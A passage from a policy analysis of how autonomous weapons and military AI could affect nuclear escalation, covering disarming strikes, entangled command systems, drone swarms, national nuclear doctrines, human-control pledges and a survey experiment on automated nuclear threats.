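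On land, A's main difficulty is delay. Horowitz points out that A would have to track many launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its missiles or aircraft, and wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved. If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a missile arrives 30 minutes after a drone spots it, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was spotted, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. If an armed drone is already overhead and strikes within a minute, the area shrinks to about 1.4 square kilometres.

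Delegated firing therefore matters more on land than at sea, because B can't protect its launchers by jamming the drones' radio links. But large numbers of drones would have to survive over B's territory before the attack began. B would probably notice them and treat their arrival as an attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes such a hunt in a conventional war, in which loitering American drones searched for hidden Iranian missiles and drones in 2026 and tried to destroy them before Iranian crews could fire. People may have approved every shot, so the case shows how well drones can search but not what delegated firing would add. The contest also lasted for months, far longer than an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have, because its first strike would give the victim a reason to fire its remaining weapons.

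AI can also help a state hide its forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception as well as for mass. The advice is about future warfare in general, but a state that can use AI to run convincing decoys could also use them to protect missile launchers.

Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which warns about one state gaining a wide lead in AI, says a fully successful attack of this kind is nearly impossible now.

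Johnson argued in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) that a country may act on its fears of a rival's military AI even if they are unfounded. In Johnson's reading, Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. RAND, an American research organisation, had raised a similar concern after workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. Government Executive (2018) reported RAND's warning that better targeting by one country might lead another to rethink the risks and rewards of building more nuclear weapons, or even of striking first.

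Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggested in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was close to building AI that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent. He thought the Cold War was a poor guide because governments then had decades to develop arms control and habits of communication, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. His argument is about AI in general, not just autonomous weapons.

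So far the visible response to such fears has been to build more weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. By the arithmetic above, a larger arsenal makes a disarming attack much harder and so gives B less reason to fire early in a crisis, but it also gives A a reason to build more weapons.

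### Attacks on shared command systems

One state can weaken another's nuclear forces without finding any launchers, by attacking the radars, satellites and communication lines those forces depend on. Many of these also serve conventional forces. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Russia's Iskander launchers also serve both purposes, because they fire missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Chernavskikh and Palayer call this mixing entanglement. In their example, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that supports both kinds of force might lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

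To explain how a conventional war could become nuclear, Johnson adapts the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to three causes: one state's search for security threatens another, war confuses everyone involved, and armed forces favour offensive plans. For example, state A might attack state B's air defences and command posts to protect its own aircraft. If some of those posts also pass orders to B's nuclear missiles, B's leaders, with poor information and little time, could mistake the attack for the start of a strike meant to destroy their nuclear forces. They may then decide to fire the missiles while their orders can still get through.

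Johnson thinks a war between the United States and China could follow this course because American forces tend to target an enemy's command systems and China keeps its nuclear and conventional missile forces close together. Johnson also cites Chinese concern about the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI to find high-priority targets. Chinese analysts fear that such weapons could overwhelm their air defences and leave commanders less time to respond.

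Much of Johnson's argument is about cyberattacks, disinformation and AI that supports human commanders, and it would hold even if people fired every weapon. Delegated targeting adds a further risk. Software trained to recognise radars may select one without accounting for whether it also serves B's nuclear forces, which an officer choosing targets could consider. A's commanders can forbid attacks near known nuclear sites, but this helps only where they know what a site does, and B has good reason to keep the most sensitive functions secret.

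How B keeps its nuclear weapons affects how dangerous the mistake would be. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning of attack. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and Chernavskikh and Palayer expect this to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding leads to escalation. But it may also make a state more afraid of a disarming attack, since one that needs hours to prepare its weapons has more to lose by waiting. Chernavskikh and Palayer also recommend several layers of human approval before any nuclear use, to catch software errors and hasty judgements. B could also separate its nuclear communications from its conventional ones, though this would cost money and show A which systems to attack.

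### Losing a conventional war too fast

B might consider using nuclear weapons because A's machines are destroying its army, even if B's nuclear weapons are themselves safe from attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that a state that believes its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. B might fire one to halt an offensive or to frighten A into ending the war.

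Johnson adds a psychological reason from prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Leaders who are losing territory or fear for their regime may therefore take risks they would not take to win something new. Johnson expects this to matter most when the United States fights a regional nuclear power, since that power usually has more at stake.

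Even without loss aversion, a simple model shows what makes the gamble attractive. Let D be B's loss from conventional defeat and R its loss if A retaliates with nuclear weapons. A limited nuclear strike has a chance h of making A stop and a chance r of bringing nuclear retaliation. Otherwise the war goes on and B loses anyway. The strike reduces B's expected loss if

r(R − D) < hD.

Suppose that nuclear retaliation would be a loss of 1,000 for B and that a limited nuclear strike has a 40% chance of making A stop. If B would otherwise lose only a disputed stretch of sea, a loss of 40, the strike makes sense only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1.7%. If B's government would otherwise fall and its leaders might die, a loss of 500, the strike makes sense if that chance is below 40%. The model probably overstates B's readiness to fire, because it leaves out moral restraint and the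 lasting harm to B from having used a nuclear weapon.

The model implies that what A's machines threaten matters more than how fast they work. B has little reason to use nuclear weapons if it quickly loses a skirmish at sea, but a strong reason if it is slowly losing a war that will end with enemy troops in its capital. Speed matters mainly because it leaves less time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist argued that slow human decisions can calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk.

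Delegation also affects h, the chance that a limited strike would make A stop. If A cannot recall its weapons, as in Leys's scenario of the lost submersibles, B has less to gain from either a nuclear strike or a ceasefire.

The danger depends on whether machines can win a conventional war quickly, and recent wars suggest that this is difficult. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, with AI helping to track and assign them, and Israel struck thousands more. The fighting still went on for months. According to the same commentary, many people before 1914 thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when in fact they helped the defender. A similar belief about AI could lead B to expect a sudden defeat that A could not inflict. Neither Iran nor Ukraine has nuclear weapons, though, so their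 wars do not show how a nuclear power would respond to an enemy's quick victory.

Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, as Horowitz points out, and A also has a reason to stop before B becomes desperate. According to RAND's summary, a 2025 article by four of its researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war, including cheaper aggression, accidents and bad advice from software. The researchers thought none was likely to start one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Their conclusion is mainly about how wars begin, so it is less reassuring about a war in which B has already lost most of its army and A is unsure where B's nuclear threshold lies.

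### Massed drones and weapons with wide effects

A defender can be overwhelmed by drones without losing territory. If A sends 1,000 drones in a night and B shoots down 95% of them, 50 still arrive. B could try to shoot down more, but each further percentage point is likely to cost more than the last. B might instead attack the airfields, factories or control centres that the drones depend on. One large missile strike on such a site could prevent more damage than a month of air defence, but it would also kill people and widen the war.

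For this to work, B has to find a target that matters. Uncrewed jets need airfields and maintenance crews, so attacking their base would do real harm. But small drones can take off from a truck, as Ukraine showed when it attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spider's Web in 2025. Bombing a control centre does little against drones that need no controller after launch. Delegation could therefore lead B to attack factories, depots or the political leaders who order the attacks instead of control sites. If B hits a command post that also serves A's nuclear forces, A could misread the attack, just as B could have misread A's.

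In an extreme case, B might look for a weapon that would disable all the drones at once, and a nuclear explosion high above the ground could appear to be one. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, by two US Army officers, defines such an explosion as a detonation above 30 kilometres, where the air is too thin to carry a destructive blast to the ground. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, which produces a burst of electromagnetic energy over a wide area. The burst can damage power grids, phone masts and other electronics. Higher explosions do less damage on the ground and more to satellites.

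The officers think that a state might consider such an explosion usable because it would kill few people directly. B's leaders could hope that if they used a nuclear weapon without destroying a city, A would not destroy one of theirs in response. But many people might die later, as hospitals, water supplies and food distribution failed for lack of power. A might also lose some of the satellites that warn it of nuclear attack, and would then have less information when deciding whether the explosion was a single desperate act or the start of a larger strike.

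B would harm itself too. An explosion over the battlefield would probably disrupt both armies. In space, the direct radiation could reach up to a fifth of all satellites in low orbit, and electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field could damage others for years. A new satellite built to last two years might survive only a couple of months. Most states that tried this would destroy some of their own satellites and many belonging to allies and companies. But a state that relies little on satellites would lose less than the United States would, and a state that set off the explosion over a distant enemy's homeland could spare its own troops.

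The explosion probably would not stop the drones. Its effect on any one device depends on the device's design, its shielding and the direction it faces, so the officers expect widespread but patchy damage. Long cables collect far more energy than small devices, though some small components are more sensitive. Cheap drones with unshielded computers might fail in large numbers, while hardened military ones might keep flying. The loss of radio and satellite links would stop many remotely piloted aircraft. It would have much less effect on a drone that finds its own target and navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, as the Russian drones used against Zaporizhzhia did. If B destroyed A's communications, such drones might keep flying with no way for A to call them back.

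Little has been written about this kind of escalation. The CSIS paper is about enemies that depend on satellites and digital networks, not about drone swarms. The idea that a state overwhelmed by drones would turn to a high-altitude nuclear explosion is an inference from the weapon's effects. No historical case or known war plan supports it. B would also have other options. Armies are developing microwave weapons that disable drones over a small area, and jamming, guns and cheap interceptor drones can all improve. A larger conventional strike on A's bases is much more plausible than a nuclear explosion, because it attacks the source of the drones without crossing the nuclear threshold.

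### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

B's response could also depend on how it classifies the weapon. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Governments often warn that they will respond more severely to an attack that uses such weapons than to an ordinary one. If B counted armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction, it might respond more severely to a swarm attack than to an artillery attack that killed the same number of people.

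Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that large, armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in this class. They could kill a great many people, and nobody could control them well enough to be sure that they spared civilians. The argument depends on delegating the decision to fire. If people made that decision, the swarm would be a large number of guided weapons that they could at least try to aim at soldiers.

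The argument also depends on the swarm being very large. If 10,000 drones attacked a city and one in five killed one person, 2,000 people would die. That toll would be comparable to those of the worst chemical attacks on civilians, but far below that of a nuclear weapon used on the same city. Any use of nerve gas counts as use of a weapon of mass destruction, but there is no natural number of drones at which an attack becomes one. Russia and Ukraine have sent hundreds of drones at each other in a single night, and neither has treated them as weapons of mass destruction, although most of those drones flew to targets that people had chosen.

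Kallenborn himself found that swarms would make poor strategic deterrents. A deterrent has to threaten terrible damage that is almost certain to occur, but small drones carry little explosive, bad weather can ground them, and B can improve its defences between attacks. If he is right on both counts, A's swarm would not frighten B enough to prevent a war, but it could give B a justification for severe retaliation.

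A government that called a swarm a weapon of mass destruction could still choose a limited conventional strike in response, and would have strong reasons to do so against a nuclear-armed attacker. When Syria attacked civilians with nerve gas in 2017, the United States responded by firing cruise missiles at an air base. An attack by an unknown party may be the larger danger. Brundage lists swarms of AI-guided drones among the means by which terrorists or other private groups could do great harm. If such a group attacked B during a crisis with A, B might blame A and retaliate. Johnson describes a similar case, in which a third party's cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system leads that state to expect a first strike from its rival.

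### How much second-strike confidence explains

Horowitz argues that states sure of their second strike take fewer risks with AI. This argument applies well to the fear of losing nuclear forces, and it is consistent with SIPRI's distinction between large and small arsenals. A state that is sure its submarines would survive a first strike can wait when A's drones appear near its missile bases. It can also wait after an attack on a shared radar, although its leaders might still misread the purpose of the attack.

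The thesis is less useful for understanding conventional defeat. If A cannot disarm B, B may feel safer making a nuclear threat or setting off a single high-altitude nuclear explosion, because it can still retaliate if A responds in kind. Confidence that it can retaliate could therefore make B less worried about losing its nuclear weapons but more willing to use them to rescue a losing army. The thesis is also of little use for understanding B's response to swarms that kill civilians, since B's anger would depend on the number of dead, not on whether its missiles were safe.

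Russia complicates the thesis because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If so, a state's willingness to take risks depends at least on the safety of its nuclear forces and the strength of its conventional forces.

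The RAND researchers' optimism also depends on second-strike forces, because nuclear deterrence can restrain A only while A believes that B's weapons would survive. If AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, it would weaken that restraint and make the other dangers worse. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all advanced faster than most experts assume.

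Horowitz acknowledges that nobody has the evidence to settle the question, but offers a model of how the risk might change over time. People trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some failures, and with experience they learn what it can do. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because armed forces may rely on faulty warning software or take risks in a crisis because they overestimate their surveillance. Their adversary might also overestimate that surveillance and fear for weapons that are in fact safe.

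To reduce the risk, Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about where they deploy autonomous systems. This could help when two patrols meet. It would do less to ease B's fear of a disarming attack, because A would not reveal how well it can track submarines, and B would not believe A if it said it could not track them.

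## What governments say would lead them to use nuclear weapons

Most nuclear-armed governments say publicly what might lead them to use nuclear weapons. Specialists call these statements declaratory policy. Russia's is the most detailed, and the only one discussed here that mentions uncrewed aircraft.

### Russia's 2024 doctrine

President Vladimir Putin approved the current Russian doctrine on 19 November 2024. It replaced a version from 2020 and widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center at Harvard University set the two lists of conditions side by side. In summary, they are:

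| Event | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Listed | Listed |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Against Russia or its allies | Also against Russian forces and sites abroad |
| Attack on critical sites that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Listed | Listed |
| Conventional attack | If it endangers "the very existence of the state" | If it creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
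| Massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones that cross Russia's border | Not listed | Listed |

The condition in the last row covers aircraft, cruise missiles and "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles", according to the official English translation of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024). Russia would need reliable data that a massive launch had taken place and that the weapons had crossed its border. The weapons would not need to carry nuclear warheads or to have hit anything, and the doctrine gives no number for "massive". The condition on ballistic missiles is looser because it applies to a launch of any size and also covers launches against Russia's allies.

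Russia could therefore decide on a nuclear response before any of the drones had picked a target, so it would make no difference whether a person or software was going to pick it. The clause also treats remotely piloted and autonomous drones alike. Delegation matters mainly because drones that need no pilot can arrive in larger groups, which Russia could more easily call massive.

Russia also keeps a list of military risks, which might grow into threats but are not in themselves grounds for nuclear use. In 2020 the list included unmanned aerial vehicles. It now includes "unmanned combat vehicles of various basing modes", which could also cover boats and ground robots.

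Some Russian specialists read the new condition broadly. In comments for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Dmitri Trenin held that a massive attack with missiles or drones would be enough for a nuclear strike, regardless of the weapons' capabilities. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thought that recent events could already have served as a pretext. Oleg Krivolapov expected the leadership to decide case by case what counts as massive and which targets matter. On this broad reading, a Ukrainian raid with several hundred drones could qualify.

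Other analysts think the clause is about an attack meant to disarm Russia or kill its leaders. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) points out that Russian planning for retaliation against ballistic missiles has for years concerned a major attack on the nuclear arsenal and the leadership, and it interprets the new condition in the same way. Grajewski, in *Russia’s Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn’t a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (2024), connects the clause to Putin's long-standing fear of a strike that would kill the leadership. If they are right, a thousand drones flying towards oil refineries would not meet the condition, but far fewer cruise missiles heading for the Kremlin and the missile bases might.

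Russia's conduct fits the narrow reading better. It did not use nuclear weapons in response to earlier drone strikes deep inside the country or to the larger raids since. But the clause permits a nuclear response without requiring one, so Moscow could still invoke the broad reading later. The narrow reading also depends on Russian officers being able to tell the two kinds of raid apart within minutes, which would be difficult if an attacker sent cheap drones ahead of its cruise missiles to confuse the radars.

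A drone attack could also fall outside the new clause and still come close to Russia's nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched its drones from trucks already inside Russia, so they did not have to cross the border. The older condition, on attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation, fits that raid better because it requires no border crossing and no minimum number of weapons. An autonomous weapon could also meet this condition by mistake most easily, if it attacked a radar that also served Russia's nuclear forces.

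The change to the condition on conventional attack may matter more in a long war. Grajewski gives the example of Ukraine seizing the Kursk region, which would not threaten Russia's existence but could now meet the condition for nuclear use. A slow defeat by an army that relied on autonomous weapons could meet the new condition much sooner than the old one. PISM also thinks the doctrine reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces. This supports Horowitz's view that such weakness leads Russia to rely on nuclear weapons earlier.

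### Other nuclear powers

American policy also allows a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) notes that the nuclear posture reviews of 2018 and 2022 both left open using nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, after a "non-nuclear strategic attack" on the United States, its allies or its partners. The 2018 review gave examples, including attacks on civilians, on infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. A drone swarm that hit any of these could qualify, whether or not people had chosen the targets.

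There is no newer posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan one and that the declaratory policy of Donald Trump's first term was "very good". The Pentagon has instead been reviewing how its forces would use nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in August Colby had no change of nuclear policy to announce and did not intend to publish that review.

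The review could still affect how an adversary judges American intentions. Colby said it would examine limited nuclear options that might keep escalation under control, which Liang takes to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, argued that having more of them would make adversaries less willing to consider nuclear use in a regional war. Liang says that some American analysts want to plan for using such weapons against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and that Colby co-wrote a 2022 report recommending plans to strike Chinese troops and arms factories. In such an invasion, the United States would be the state deciding whether to use nuclear weapons to avoid a conventional defeat, and the invading force might include many uncrewed ships and aircraft.

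Britain comes closest to naming a new technology as a reason for nuclear use. In its 2021 defence and foreign policy review, it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It reserved the right to reconsider this promise if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made that necessary. Autonomous swarms might one day count as such a technology, but only if they could do comparable harm. France says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, to protect vital interests that its presidents deliberately leave undefined. It might first fire a single nuclear warning shot.

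China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. The promise rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack, even one that destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles. Foreign analysts doubt that China would keep the promise after such an attack, and Chinese military writers have debated whether it should.

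India has a similar policy, with an exception announced in 2003 for major chemical or biological attacks. That exception would not cover drone swarms, even if India agreed with Kallenborn that large ones are weapons of mass destruction. Russia's doctrine covers weapons of mass destruction of any type, so Moscow could treat a swarm attack as grounds for nuclear use by classifying the swarm as one.

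Pakistan refuses to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not published a full doctrine. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning staff, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if its existence was at stake. He said this could happen if India conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it politically. A drone attack that destroyed much of Pakistan's air force on the ground could meet the second of these conditions.

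None of these policies distinguishes autonomous weapons from other conventional weapons. A state that wanted to do so would have to define autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks have no agreed definition. Before responding to an attack, the state would also have to find out whether a person or a machine had chosen the target. The declared thresholds mostly concern the harm an attack does and the assets it threatens, which a government can judge more easily.

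The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, described the May 2025 conflict with India as the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. He gave it as an example of the dangers of AI, and Kidwai's four cases still depend on what an attack destroys or threatens.

### Promises to keep people in control

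Governments have been more willing to promise that people will control nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The promise covers how leaders get their information as well as the decision itself.

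The United States has since repeated the commitment in several forms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

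In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted a public declaration. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes the agreement as useful because it eased concern about automated decisions and showed that major powers could agree on the subject. But a leader could keep this promise while relying on software to detect an attack and recommend a response, even if automation bias led the leader to accept a false warning.

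Biden and Xi promised very little about other military uses of AI. The White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon* calls for developing the technology in "a prudent and responsible manner", so an American drone or a Chinese ship could fire on its own without breaking the agreement.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the forces' command system. The law leaves unclear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would carry out orders given in advance. If officers carried it out, the launch would not be automated, though an adversary could not easily tell the difference.

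In December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to turn the separate promises into a common rule. Its Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It mentions that states are putting AI into weapons generally, but makes no demand about who fires conventional ones.

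The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, so China must have abstained.

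The vote is weak evidence that any of these states plans to automate nuclear launch. Britain, France and the United States had already promised much of what the resolution demands. They may have objected to the Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear forces, or to publishing details. The United States has also resisted international rules on AI generally. Its delegate Michael Kratsios had told a UN meeting that it rejected any centralised international control of AI.

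On the same day, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, but Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution calls for more talks and for work towards a possible agreement on these weapons, but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each shot.

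Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in Washington in September 2026, after which both governments announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which match closely except that the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence". At the summit, Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

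Such a channel could help after a clash between drones, if the two governments agreed to use it for that. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to deal with other problems, such as AI agents breaking into computer networks or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments might not require reports of lesser incidents, such as a collision between two patrol drones.

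In November Presidents Trump and Xi reached their first agreement on military AI that went beyond nuclear weapons. They met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

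Those two descriptions would affect a drone patrol very differently. If people must take part in every military decision, the drones could not choose a target and fire by themselves. If people need only take part in launching a major operation, an admiral could order the patrol and leave the targeting and firing to the drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. They also have not settled which operations count as major.

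American defence plans are easier to reconcile with the narrower rule. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, partly to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported that year. Such attacks could cause accidental escalation.

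The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

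A commander could exercise human judgment in this sense in advance, by choosing where a weapon patrols, what it may attack and when to switch it on. The nuclear promise is much stricter, because it requires a person to take part in carrying out the president's order. An adversary that trusted both policies could be confident that no American machine would launch a nuclear weapon by itself, but it could not assume that an American drone would wait for a person's approval before firing a conventional missile.

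The directive may soon change more often. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, which set a deadline of 3 September for the update, also ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision. Frequent changes could help the rules keep up with the technology, but would also make them less reassuring to an adversary, who would not know what next year's version would allow.

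Congress may limit how much the Pentagon can delegate to machines. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would make the human judgment requirement harder to drop, but could still let commanders delegate individual shots.

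### How much declared thresholds reveal

Governments often keep their nuclear thresholds deliberately vague. If Russia announced that it would use nuclear weapons against a raid of 1,000 drones, Ukraine could send 900 without crossing that threshold. Without a stated number, Ukraine may stop well short of 900 to be safe, or may conclude that Russia is bluffing. The Russian doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles. Krivolapov notes that the United States also avoids specifying its conditions for nuclear use.

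The wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine is also aimed at foreign audiences. Grajewski argues that Putin would be unlikely to study the clauses before deciding on nuclear use, and that the doctrine serves mainly to make adversaries fear the consequences of testing Russia. Kimball (2024) notes in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* that the new doctrine appeared days after reports that Biden had let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deeper into Russia. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general quoted by the Belfer Center, thought that the doctrine had considerably lowered the threshold for nuclear use but that the West would not believe it.

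The new wording in Russia's 2024 doctrine may describe a threshold for nuclear use that Russia already had, not a change in its plans. Russia kept its nuclear policies secret until 2020. Grajewski cites a source in the Russian Security Council who said that the secret 2010 version already treated the loss of sovereignty and territorial integrity as the main condition for nuclear use. The Belfer Center adds that Russian forces appear to have practised nuclear responses to threats against the country's territory for years before the doctrine mentioned such threats.

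Declared thresholds can mislead in either direction. The Belfer Center cites reports that Putin considered using nuclear weapons against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the second half of 2022, and that American intelligence agencies put the chance at 50%. Neither Russian doctrine in force at the time provided for nuclear use in that situation. Since 2024, Russia has refrained from using nuclear weapons despite drone raids that some Russian specialists think could justify a nuclear response.

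These statements are better evidence of what governments want to deter than of what they would do. Threats are easy to publish, and Russia has threatened nuclear use over a long list of dangers. It added uncrewed vehicles and massive air raids to that list, but not weapons that choose their own targets. This suggests that, at least in 2024, Russia worried more about the scale of an attack than about who or what chose the targets. India's and Pakistan's policies are weaker evidence on this point because they date from the early 2000s, before armies had small drones that could find a target on their own.

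## Survey experiments on threats and attacks made by machines

Researchers use survey experiments to test, on a small scale, how officials or voters would react if they learned that a machine was behind a threat or an attack. A government's published doctrine does not show this. The researchers describe an imaginary crisis, change one detail at random between respondents and compare the answers. In a large sample, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to that detail. But respondents risk nothing by their answers, and a cabinet under attack might decide differently.

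The most relevant experiment is about automated nuclear launch. Surveys about autonomous conventional weapons have mostly measured whether people want their own side to use them, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond if an enemy used them.

### A nuclear threat controlled by a computer

For *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia still has Vladimir Putin in power and a large nuclear arsenal. Putin publicly threatens to "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

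Some respondents then read that "Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons". Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies also confirmed that the system was switched on.

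Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 British citizens through the survey platform Prolific. In February 2024 they recruited about 1,060 more and removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it and the original wording could have exaggerated the contrast between the two threats. In October 2024 they put the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament through the polling company YouGov. Because there were so few MPs, they showed each one both threats, in random order.

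The table compares answers about the automated threat with answers about the human-controlled one. The MPs' exact percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025).

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses Putin's line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
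| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

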